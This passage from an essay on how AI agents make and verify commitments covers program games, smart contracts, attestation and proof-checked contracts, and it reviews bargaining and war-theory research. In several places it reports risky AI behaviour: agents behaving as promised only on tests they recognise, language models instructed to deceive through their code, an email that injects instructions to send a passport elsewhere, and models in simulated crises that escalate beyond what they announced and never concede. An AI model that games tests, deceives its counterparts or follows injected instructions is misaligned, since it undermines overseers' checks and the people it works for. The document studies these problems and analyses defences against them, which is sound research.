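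Reputation is another option, but the survey describes it as weak evidence when the stakes rise over time, because an agent has reason to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it plans to do later. A commenter replied that this problem should partly correct itself. If honesty at low stakes is weak evidence, fewer agents will be honest just for show, which will make such honesty stronger evidence.

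### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code and then acts, so a player can commit to a rule such as "cooperate only with programs that will cooperate with me". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such games using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

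The program DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can also prove the statement itself. Switching to a program that defects against DupocBot gains a player nothing, because DupocBot then finds no proof and defects too.

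Readable code makes aggressive commitments verifiable as well. In the example game, the responder should concede if it can prove that the claimant's program never accepts less than 8, so the claimant has a reason to publish such a program before the responder chooses its own.

Some facts about a program may be impossible to prove even with complete access to its code. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is one particular rival program. Against DupocBot, its search for a proof fails, so it cooperates. But before DupocBot can rely on this, it has to prove that a search for proofs up to length *k* fails, and its own proof can be no longer than *k*. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open problem in logic. If it doesn't exist, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates.

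Duclaux and colleagues then limit each program's information to a set of probabilities for which program its opponent has submitted, as might happen if an agent could identify only the family of models it was facing. They prove that reading code makes no difference to the pure equilibrium outcomes if both players have "undetectable deviations". A player has these if it can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. The replacement doesn't change the opponent's response, so each player is in effect choosing an action in the ordinary game.

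This generalizes the argument about easy faking, but it doesn't always lead to peace. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it brings back mutual defection. In bargaining by letter, where a moderate agent gives way to a firm one, it leaves the two equilibria in which exactly one side holds firm.

An agent can break a commitment without being detected when the check consists of running it on test cases it can recognize. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, it can behave as promised on every test input and do something else on all the others. Testing therefore deters an agent only if it cannot tell the tests from the real negotiation, and developers already worry that AI models can tell them apart.

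In simulations with eight programs, cooperation mostly rose gradually as transparency increased from none to full. This was true of both the most cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that evolved in a population, except in narrow ranges where transparency was low. The simulations covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the ability to commit helps both sides. In a commitment race, the same gradual increase in transparency would also make it easier to commit to unfair demands.

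### How well language models read code

Most AI agents are not short programs, but language models can write such programs and read those written by others. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models read 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds of a game against an opponent that always cooperates.

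The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted the programs' behavior correctly 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and strategy names. It was still right 84% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies. Weaker models did much better when told to reason step by step, with one improving from 40% to 80%. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

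If errors in both directions were equally common, 88% accuracy would be well above the 73% at which binding becomes worthwhile in the example game. A responder that relied on a model this accurate could give claimants a reason to bind themselves. Newer models probably read code more accurately. But the programs in the test came from a public library, and their authors were not trying to mislead anyone. A claimant that wants to look bound will write code that is hard to interpret correctly.

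Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested deception by having copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some copies were told to deceive where it helped, including through how they presented their code. They did not do substantially better than their opponents, which suggests that code is hard to disguise from a reader of similar ability, though a more capable agent might manage it.

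In these experiments, the researchers ran the program each player submitted. Two agents that meet over a network have no third party to do this, so an agent can show one program and run another. Reading an agent's code is therefore useful only if something else guarantees that the agent is running that code.

### Deposits held by smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and release it under rules everyone can read. If its authors left themselves no way to change it, they cannot cancel it later. A smart contract could therefore replace the third party in Schelling's house sale.

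Suppose the claimant deposits 6, and the contract destroys the deposit if the claimant accepts less than 8. Settling for 5 would leave the claimant with −1, while no deal would leave it with 0, so it holds firm. The responder can check both the deposit and the rule. Unlike Schelling's seller, who could pay the third party to release the buyer, the responder can't pay the contract to release the claimant.

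The responder can confirm that the deposit exists, but not that the claimant would lose money by backing down. The claimant's owner may have promised to cover the loss. If the contract sends the deposit to another account instead of destroying it, that account may belong to the claimant. The two sides could also record a deal at 8, so that the claimant keeps its deposit, and have the claimant hand back 3 separately.

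A smart contract binds only what happens on the blockchain, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. It has to rely on somebody's report about anything that happens elsewhere. A smart contract is therefore enough for agents bargaining over digital money, but much less useful for agents bargaining over land or future behaviour.

A commenter on the 2020 survey proposed using a blockchain to commit an agent to a particular neural network, which others could then examine. This would stop the agent from secretly switching networks. Others would still have to work out what the network will do, so the problem of an agent recognizing when it is being tested would remain.

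### Chips that identify their software

Remote attestation addresses the problem that an agent could show others one program and run another. A processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of code they have read. If the chip works as intended, a valid signature and a matching fingerprint prove that a genuine processor is running that code.

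Attestation doesn't prove what the code will do. The responder can find that out by reading a short program, but with a large neural network, it may know exactly which network it faces and still be unable to predict how that network will negotiate. Attestation also doesn't cover other machines that the claimant's owner controls, one of which might be running an agent with permission to concede.

Attestation has also been defeated in practice, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not a guarantee. The claimant would gain from a false signature and often controls the machine its agent runs on. A responder that treats attestation as infallible makes the mistake, described earlier, of trusting a test too much.

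### Actions that need a proof

Ciliberto and colleagues combine attestation with proofs that a computer can check. Their method makes no attempt to find out what an agent intends. Instead, it prevents the agent from acting until the agent has proved that the action respects an agreed contract. It works as follows:

1. The parties write a contract in a formal language. It states which constraints must hold at every moment, which tools the agent may use, what counts as completing the task and when the contract ends.
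2. The agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock, whose software anyone can inspect. Both parties use attestation to check which version is running. The Airlock holds the money, passwords or documents that the contract covers, and the agent can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools.
3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a proof that the constraints will hold throughout the operation. The Airlock works out for itself which statement needs proving, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.
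4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens and the agent receives an error message.
5. The contract ends when the agent proves that it has completed the task, which releases any payment due, or when a condition such as a deadline triggers a refund.

The agent must prove that its action will not violate the constraints at any point. Let C(*s*) mean that the state *s* satisfies the constraints, and let D(*s*, *s′*) mean that, according to a model of the tool, an action starting in *s* might pass through the state *s′*. For every state *s* that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, it must prove that C(*s′*) holds for every *s′* with D(*s*, *s′*). It must also prove that at least one such *s′* exists, because otherwise an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically. Finding a proof takes time,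 so the proof must also allow for changes that may happen before the action starts.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an agreed AI model, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. No rating is on record, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and when it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock blocks that too, whether or not the email is detected as an attack. The agency receives 300 euros only when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted.

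The paper proves that the constraints hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs, the models cover everything the tools can really do, the Airlock's own routine steps respect the contract, and the Airlock runs as designed. The proof is about recorded states, so it protects the real world only if the records are accurate, the constraints express what the parties wanted, and the agent can act only through the Airlock.

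### Using such a contract to make a demand

A claimant could use this method to bind itself to 8. The contract would forbid its agent to accept a smaller share. No valid proof could show that accepting 5 respects the contract, so the Airlock would block the concession. For anything the contract covers, *t* would be close to 1 and *f* close to 0. The commitment would therefore be much closer to fully verifiable than if a responder could only question the agent.

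Ciliberto and colleagues designed the method for purchases and services, but acknowledge that credible commitments can also make threats more credible. They suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces them.

Such a contract would bind the claimant, the agent inside the Airlock, but not its owner. The owner could send another agent to accept 5, unless the Airlock also held whatever the two sides were bargaining over. The commitment is therefore strongest when they are dividing money or data that the Airlock can keep. A deadline weakens the commitment, because a patient responder can wait until the contract expires.

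The method also has practical limits. An agent may not find a proof in time even when its action is safe. A contract may also fail to say what the parties meant. For example, a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet evaluated how well the method works in practice, and they analyse only one agent under one contract. A commitment race involves at least two agents, but they leave the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper.

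The work of writing proofs by hand was long a serious obstacle to methods of this kind, but language models are now reducing it. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a recent project that used a language model to develop a substantial proof that a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, works correctly. Duclaux and colleagues had language models write most of the 159,000 lines of formal mathematics behind their results, which took about two months.

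It doesn't matter who wrote these proofs, because a separate program checks them. A claimant can produce evidence that a responder will accept even if neither trusts the other. As proofs become easier to produce, making a real commitment takes less extra effort compared with faking one, which weakens the argument that agents will prefer to fake. But these proofs cover mathematics and ordinary software, not what a neural network will decide, which is why the Airlock controls the agent's actions from outside.

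### Judging a model by its record

Without such a system, a responder has to judge a claimant by what it has said and done before. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how language models do this in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it would do. Both sides then privately chose their actions at the same time, and these could differ from what they had announced. The models remembered each other's earlier behaviour, with recent turns counting for more.

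Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72–75% of turns, and Gemini did so in 50%. Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 as highly credible in the short term about half the time, and Gemini 21% of the time.

Averages like these can hide the pattern that matters most. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude's behaviour depended on how far it escalated:

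| Level of Claude's action | Matched its announcement | Did less than announced | Did more than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude was fairly reliable when the stakes were low and much less reliable when they were high, as the 2020 survey had warned. Its opponents didn't adapt, although they could see the pattern in their records of earlier turns. The table sorts turns by what Claude did, so it doesn't show how often a severe threat was empty. For example, an empty threat of nuclear war would count in the first row.

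The models' predictions were reasonably good in games without a deadline, missing by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. But when they underestimated an opponent, they missed by 135 to 179 points on average, more than the distance from nuclear signalling to a nuclear demonstration. Acknowledging their own weaknesses didn't help much. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

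The worst errors came when an opponent's circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. With a deadline approaching, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it announced, so Gemini discounted its threats, which is normally sensible, and expected a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war, and Gemini was destroyed.

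No player in these games could bind itself, so the games don't provide values for *t* and *f*. But they suggest that a long record of keeping or breaking one's word is a poor substitute for verification when the stakes suddenly rise.

### Whether models discount claims they cannot check

If the argument about easy faking is right, responders should ignore unsupported claims and claimants should back down when refused. The evidence on responders is mixed, because the models Shi and colleagues tested differed in how they treated announcements.

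The clearest case was a game in which five diners split a bill equally and each does better by ordering the expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Shi and colleagues placed one Llama 4 Maverick agent among four agents running another model:

| The other four diners | Llama's average when it announced first | The others' average | Llama's average when it announced last |
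|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |

When the other agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama ordered it too, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama did worse when it heard more announcements before making its own. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama acts as if announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as nonbinding.

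Another possible explanation is that Llama prefers the cheap meal in this game, whatever anyone says. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, so they weren't following each other's announcements. The losses were also much smaller in the other five games, so the result doesn't show that Llama would give in to any agent that claimed to be bound.

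GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved more as the argument predicts when they played each other. In the first round, about nine in ten agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. These false announcements fooled nobody, and by the fourth round all the agents truthfully announced the expensive meal. They still ended up with the worse outcome of 2 each.

In Payne's simulations, models rarely gave in to pressure. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or other nuclear-level action, and 18% of the time after actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. The models were often resisting actions, not just announcements, so announcing a commitment would usually have failed to win concessions from them.

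But no model made a concession in any game, although the scale included eight options for doing so, from a minor concession to complete surrender. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which happened in about 7% of cases. When both sides were copies of Claude, each rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh.

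Refusing a claimant that keeps fighting like this is as damaging as refusing one that is actually bound, even though either side could have stopped. Payne suggests that the models' training may have made concessions unlikely, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

The simulation's design may also have contributed. It described some leaders as unpredictable or tolerant of risk, and every game ended with a winner, so the models could not settle on anything like an even split. Agents bargaining over a price might be much more willing to compromise.

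## What is lost when promises cannot be verified

An agent that cannot prove it will hold out for 8 also cannot prove it will keep a peace agreement. Disbelief does little harm in the example game, because two unbound agents split the surplus. But many settlements last only if one side later keeps a promise it would rather break, and disbelief in that promise can itself start the conflict.

### How war can follow from an impossible promise

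Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer. Fearon gives two main reasons why states may still fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Being unable to commit can cause a war even if each side knows everything about the other.

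Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can commit to leaving the other alone. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the loser won't survive to take part in them.

A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose that agents A and B share 10 units a year for two years. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on, but fighting destroys 20% of it. B would win 90% of the time this year. By next year, A will be capable enough to win 90% of the time.

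1. If they fight now, 16 of the 20 units survive. B gets 14.4 on average and A gets 1.6.
2. Both would do better under a deal that gives B all 10 units this year and 5 next year. B would get 15 and A would get 5.
3. Next year, however, A could get 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 by fighting. It won't settle for 5, so B can expect at most 2.8.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 12.8 to B, and B attacks now.

Neither agent has made a mistake or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, so B may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack next year.

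In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down if the rising side's gain in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting now. In the example, A's gain is 7.2 − 1.6 = 5.6 and the surplus is 20 − 16 = 4. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. A temporarily weak government may be unable to placate rebels by promising them regional control, because they expect it to break the promise once it recovers.

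Before the First World War, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims that this problem made Germany more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

Being unable to make a credible threat can also lead to war. Suppose A's chance of winning rises only to 60%, but A can dictate the terms next year. B could then get only 3.2 by fighting, so A has no reason to offer it more. Peace is therefore worth at most 13.2 to B, so B attacks now. If B could bind itself to fight next year unless it received 5, A would agree, because A would get only 4.8 by fighting. B would then get 15 in total and would not need to attack now. Fearon makes the same point about declining states.

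### Promising restraint with powerful AI

AI could shift power very quickly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that commitment problems are especially likely in conflicts between AI and humanity. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival.

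A reputation for keeping promises is weak evidence when the stakes rise, and it is also weak evidence among AI agents. A penalty for breaking a promise that looks large now may also become trivial to a state with far more power. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that if a state's advantage is decisive, nobody else can punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest add that even a sincere promise may not survive a change of leaders or aims. Promises by AI agents may be even less durable, since a developer can retrain or replace the agents overnight.

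Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether the shift will happen at all. The example supports them, because B can accept peace without any promise if it thinks there is less than a 75% chance that A's odds will shift from 10%. Modest reassurance may then be enough.

### When others can partly check a promise

Suppose A says it has bound itself to the deal that gives B 10 units this year and 5 next year. If B believes this, A gets 5 if bound and 7.2 if not. If B doesn't believe it, B attacks and A gets 1.6 either way. If B can't test the claim, A does better by faking the commitment. B foresees this and attacks, and the two sides lose 4 units between them. The logic is the same as in the argument about fake threats, except that here it leads to war.

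Now suppose B can run a test that is equally accurate for real and fake promises, and attacks if A fails it. A does better by binding itself if the test is more than 62% accurate. The threshold for the demand for 8 was 73%, so a test that is 70% accurate could give an agent a reason to make the promise but not the threat.

The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but the difference has a more general cause. An agent bound to a demand is much worse off than a faker if it fails the test, because the faker can back down while the bound agent collides with the responder. An agent bound to keep the peace is no worse off than a faker if it fails, because B attacks either one. False alarms therefore discourage threats more than they discourage promises.

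B still needs some initial trust. It should accept the deal only if it is at least 73% sure that A is bound. If A passes the 70% test, B will be that sure only if it already thought the chance that A was bound was at least 53%. A could offer 7 next year instead of 5, which would lower the confidence B needs from 73% to 38%. But A would then gain more by cheating, so the test would have to be more than 80% accurate to make A bind itself.

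### Why a promise may be easier to verify than a threat

The 2020 survey *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, by Anni Leskelä, argues that AI systems may find it easier to make credible promises than credible threats. Many ways of verifying a commitment require work from both sides. A partner who expects to gain from an agreement will do its share, while the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. Leskelä compares the agent making the threat to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Agents that jointly build a system to judge commitments could also forbid its use for extortion.

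Leskelä makes an exception for simple destructive devices, which work well for threats but could not represent a complicated trade agreement. Still, even a simple device must correctly detect whether the target has complied, and Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly triggered nuclear launches.

Simple measures can also support some promises. Fearon suggests that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In the two-year example, A could make a deal possible by giving up enough power to keep its chance of winning next year below 70%. B would then have to check only what A can do, not what it intends. If A is software, though, A may find it hard to show that it hasn't kept a copy of what it gave up.

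The claim that targets won't want to look is also doubtful. Suppose that 10% of those who demand 8 are bound and responders refuse everyone. A responder that could identify the bound claimants would get 2 from them instead of 0, so it should be willing to give up to 0.2 per encounter to look. Massey's responders had the same motive to give up some of their payoff for information.

A third party may also do the checking. Leskelä suggests that agents could sell each other evaluations, and that intermediaries between agents that don't trust each other might earn part of the resulting surplus. An inspector could also profit from threats. In the example game, a claimant gets 8 instead of 5 if it is believed, so it would pay up to 3 for a convincing certificate. The target gets 2 instead of 5 if the inspector certifies the threat, so it would pay up to 3 to prevent that. The inspection doesn't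 require the target's cooperation, and the target may find the result hard to ignore.

The argument is therefore most convincing for complicated agreements that only the parties can check. If a crude device is enough, or inspectors will certify anything for a fee, threats may be at least as easy to verify as promises.

### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

Agents that cannot agree on how to divide something may still agree on a less destructive way to fight over it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' bargaining strategies that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni argues that such changes are unusually robust because the agents don't have to share a standard of fairness or give up any bargaining power.

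In one version, simulated conflict, the agents make the same demands as before, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Powell describes a similar solution for states fighting over something indivisible. They could draw lots, with each state having the same chance of winning as it would in a war, much as companies choose binding arbitration over a lawsuit. This works only if the loser is bound to accept the result.

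DiGiovanni gives an example in which A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each adds a clause to its program that applies only if the other has one too. Under the clause, both keep their original demands, but if bargaining fails, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device. If the device would leave each side with −55 and the takeover attempts would leave each with 2 on average, the clause makes each side 57 better off on average when bargaining fails.

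The clause could backfire by making B less afraid of failure. Suppose B would have demanded 50% without the clause but demands 80% because of it. A then gets 2 when it could have had 5. A should therefore accept the clause only if B demands the same share as it would have if A had refused to take part. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to use this kind of renegotiation. Each can also secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome.

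These results depend heavily on verification. A has to know that B will honour the clause, and also what B would have demanded in a situation that never arose. A can't know either if nothing can be verified. B also has less reason to build a doomsday device, because it can't prove the device is real. But if B builds one anyway and A defies it, thinking it's a bluff, the device still goes off.

Partial verification could be worse for this proposal, because agents might be able to prove their threats before they can prove that it is safe to accept the clause. A doomsday device is fairly easy to show to others, while a neural network's hypothetical demands are not.

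Another version, the surrogate goal, can work despite some doubt. An agent gives its successor an additional goal that others can threaten instead of the original one, so that a threat, if carried out, damages only the surrogate. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. A threatener will target the surrogate only if it expects the successor to give in as readily as it would have to a threat against the original goal. DiGiovanni suggests that if the threatener doubts this, the successor can compensate by giving in more readily. For instance, if the threatener would lose 1 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, the successor might respond as if the threat were against the original goal and the loss were 2.

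### Promises that others can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that require only that others can see afterwards whether each side kept its promise. Neither side has to inspect the other's reasoning. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy.

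Before acting, each country writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have agreed in advance what they will really do for each combination, sometimes with the help of a public lottery. The agreement changes their payoffs as follows:

| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
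| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last case, but their formula gives −4, the average payoff of a coin flip between joint control and naval war.) Since the two games have the same structure, the countries should make the same choices in both. Whatever they choose, neither ends up worse off than in the original game.

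The countries still have to carry out the result of the token game, and one that does badly may want to ignore it. Courts or the risk to its reputation could deter that country, because everyone can see what it does. This agreement therefore needs much less transparency than DiGiovanni's clause. But it doesn't solve the problem of shifting power, because a country that becomes powerful enough can break its promise openly.

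DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments could rule them out. An agent that has bound itself unconditionally to a demand and a doomsday device can't later add a clause allowing for them. Developers could also accidentally rule out surrogate goals by forbidding an AI to change its values. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

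### Giving agents time to withdraw

A protocol called Boomerang would give agents time to notice incompatible commitments before they become binding. The agents register their commitments in a shared system that everybody trusts to record the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. The main rules are:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, for example an hour.
2. Before the hour is up, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. A cryptographic code fixes the decision without revealing it, and the agent reveals it after the deadline.
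3. An agent's decision may depend on what another agent decides only if the other agent's deadline comes first.

Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment. This stops agents from pressuring others by proving early that they won't withdraw.

Suppose A registers a demand for 8 at noon, and B registers the same demand a minute later without having seen A's. Normally the demands would conflict and both agents would get nothing. Under the protocol, B can decide to withdraw if A doesn't, but A cannot make its decision depend on B's. Naturally, A then keeps its demand and gets 8, while B withdraws and gets 2. B could still refuse to withdraw, hoping A will, but that is much riskier when both know who came first. Another rule lets B use the delay to propose a deal that is better for both and takes effect only if A withdraws.

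The protocol reduces accidental collisions, but agents now race to register, because the first to do so gets 6 more than the second.

How well the registry works also depends on what agents can prove outside it. If nobody can verify commitments made elsewhere, agents gain nothing by making them, and the registry is the only way to be believed. But if others can test such commitments fairly accurately, an agent can avoid the registry's delay by deleting its own ability to concede and inviting them to check.

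An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay an intermediary to seal and submit it. As long as the intermediary keeps the code secret, nobody else can prove what the decision is and cancel the commitment. The announcement is then as credible as the intermediary is reliable, so a trustworthy intermediary would bring back the early pressure that the protocol is meant to prevent.
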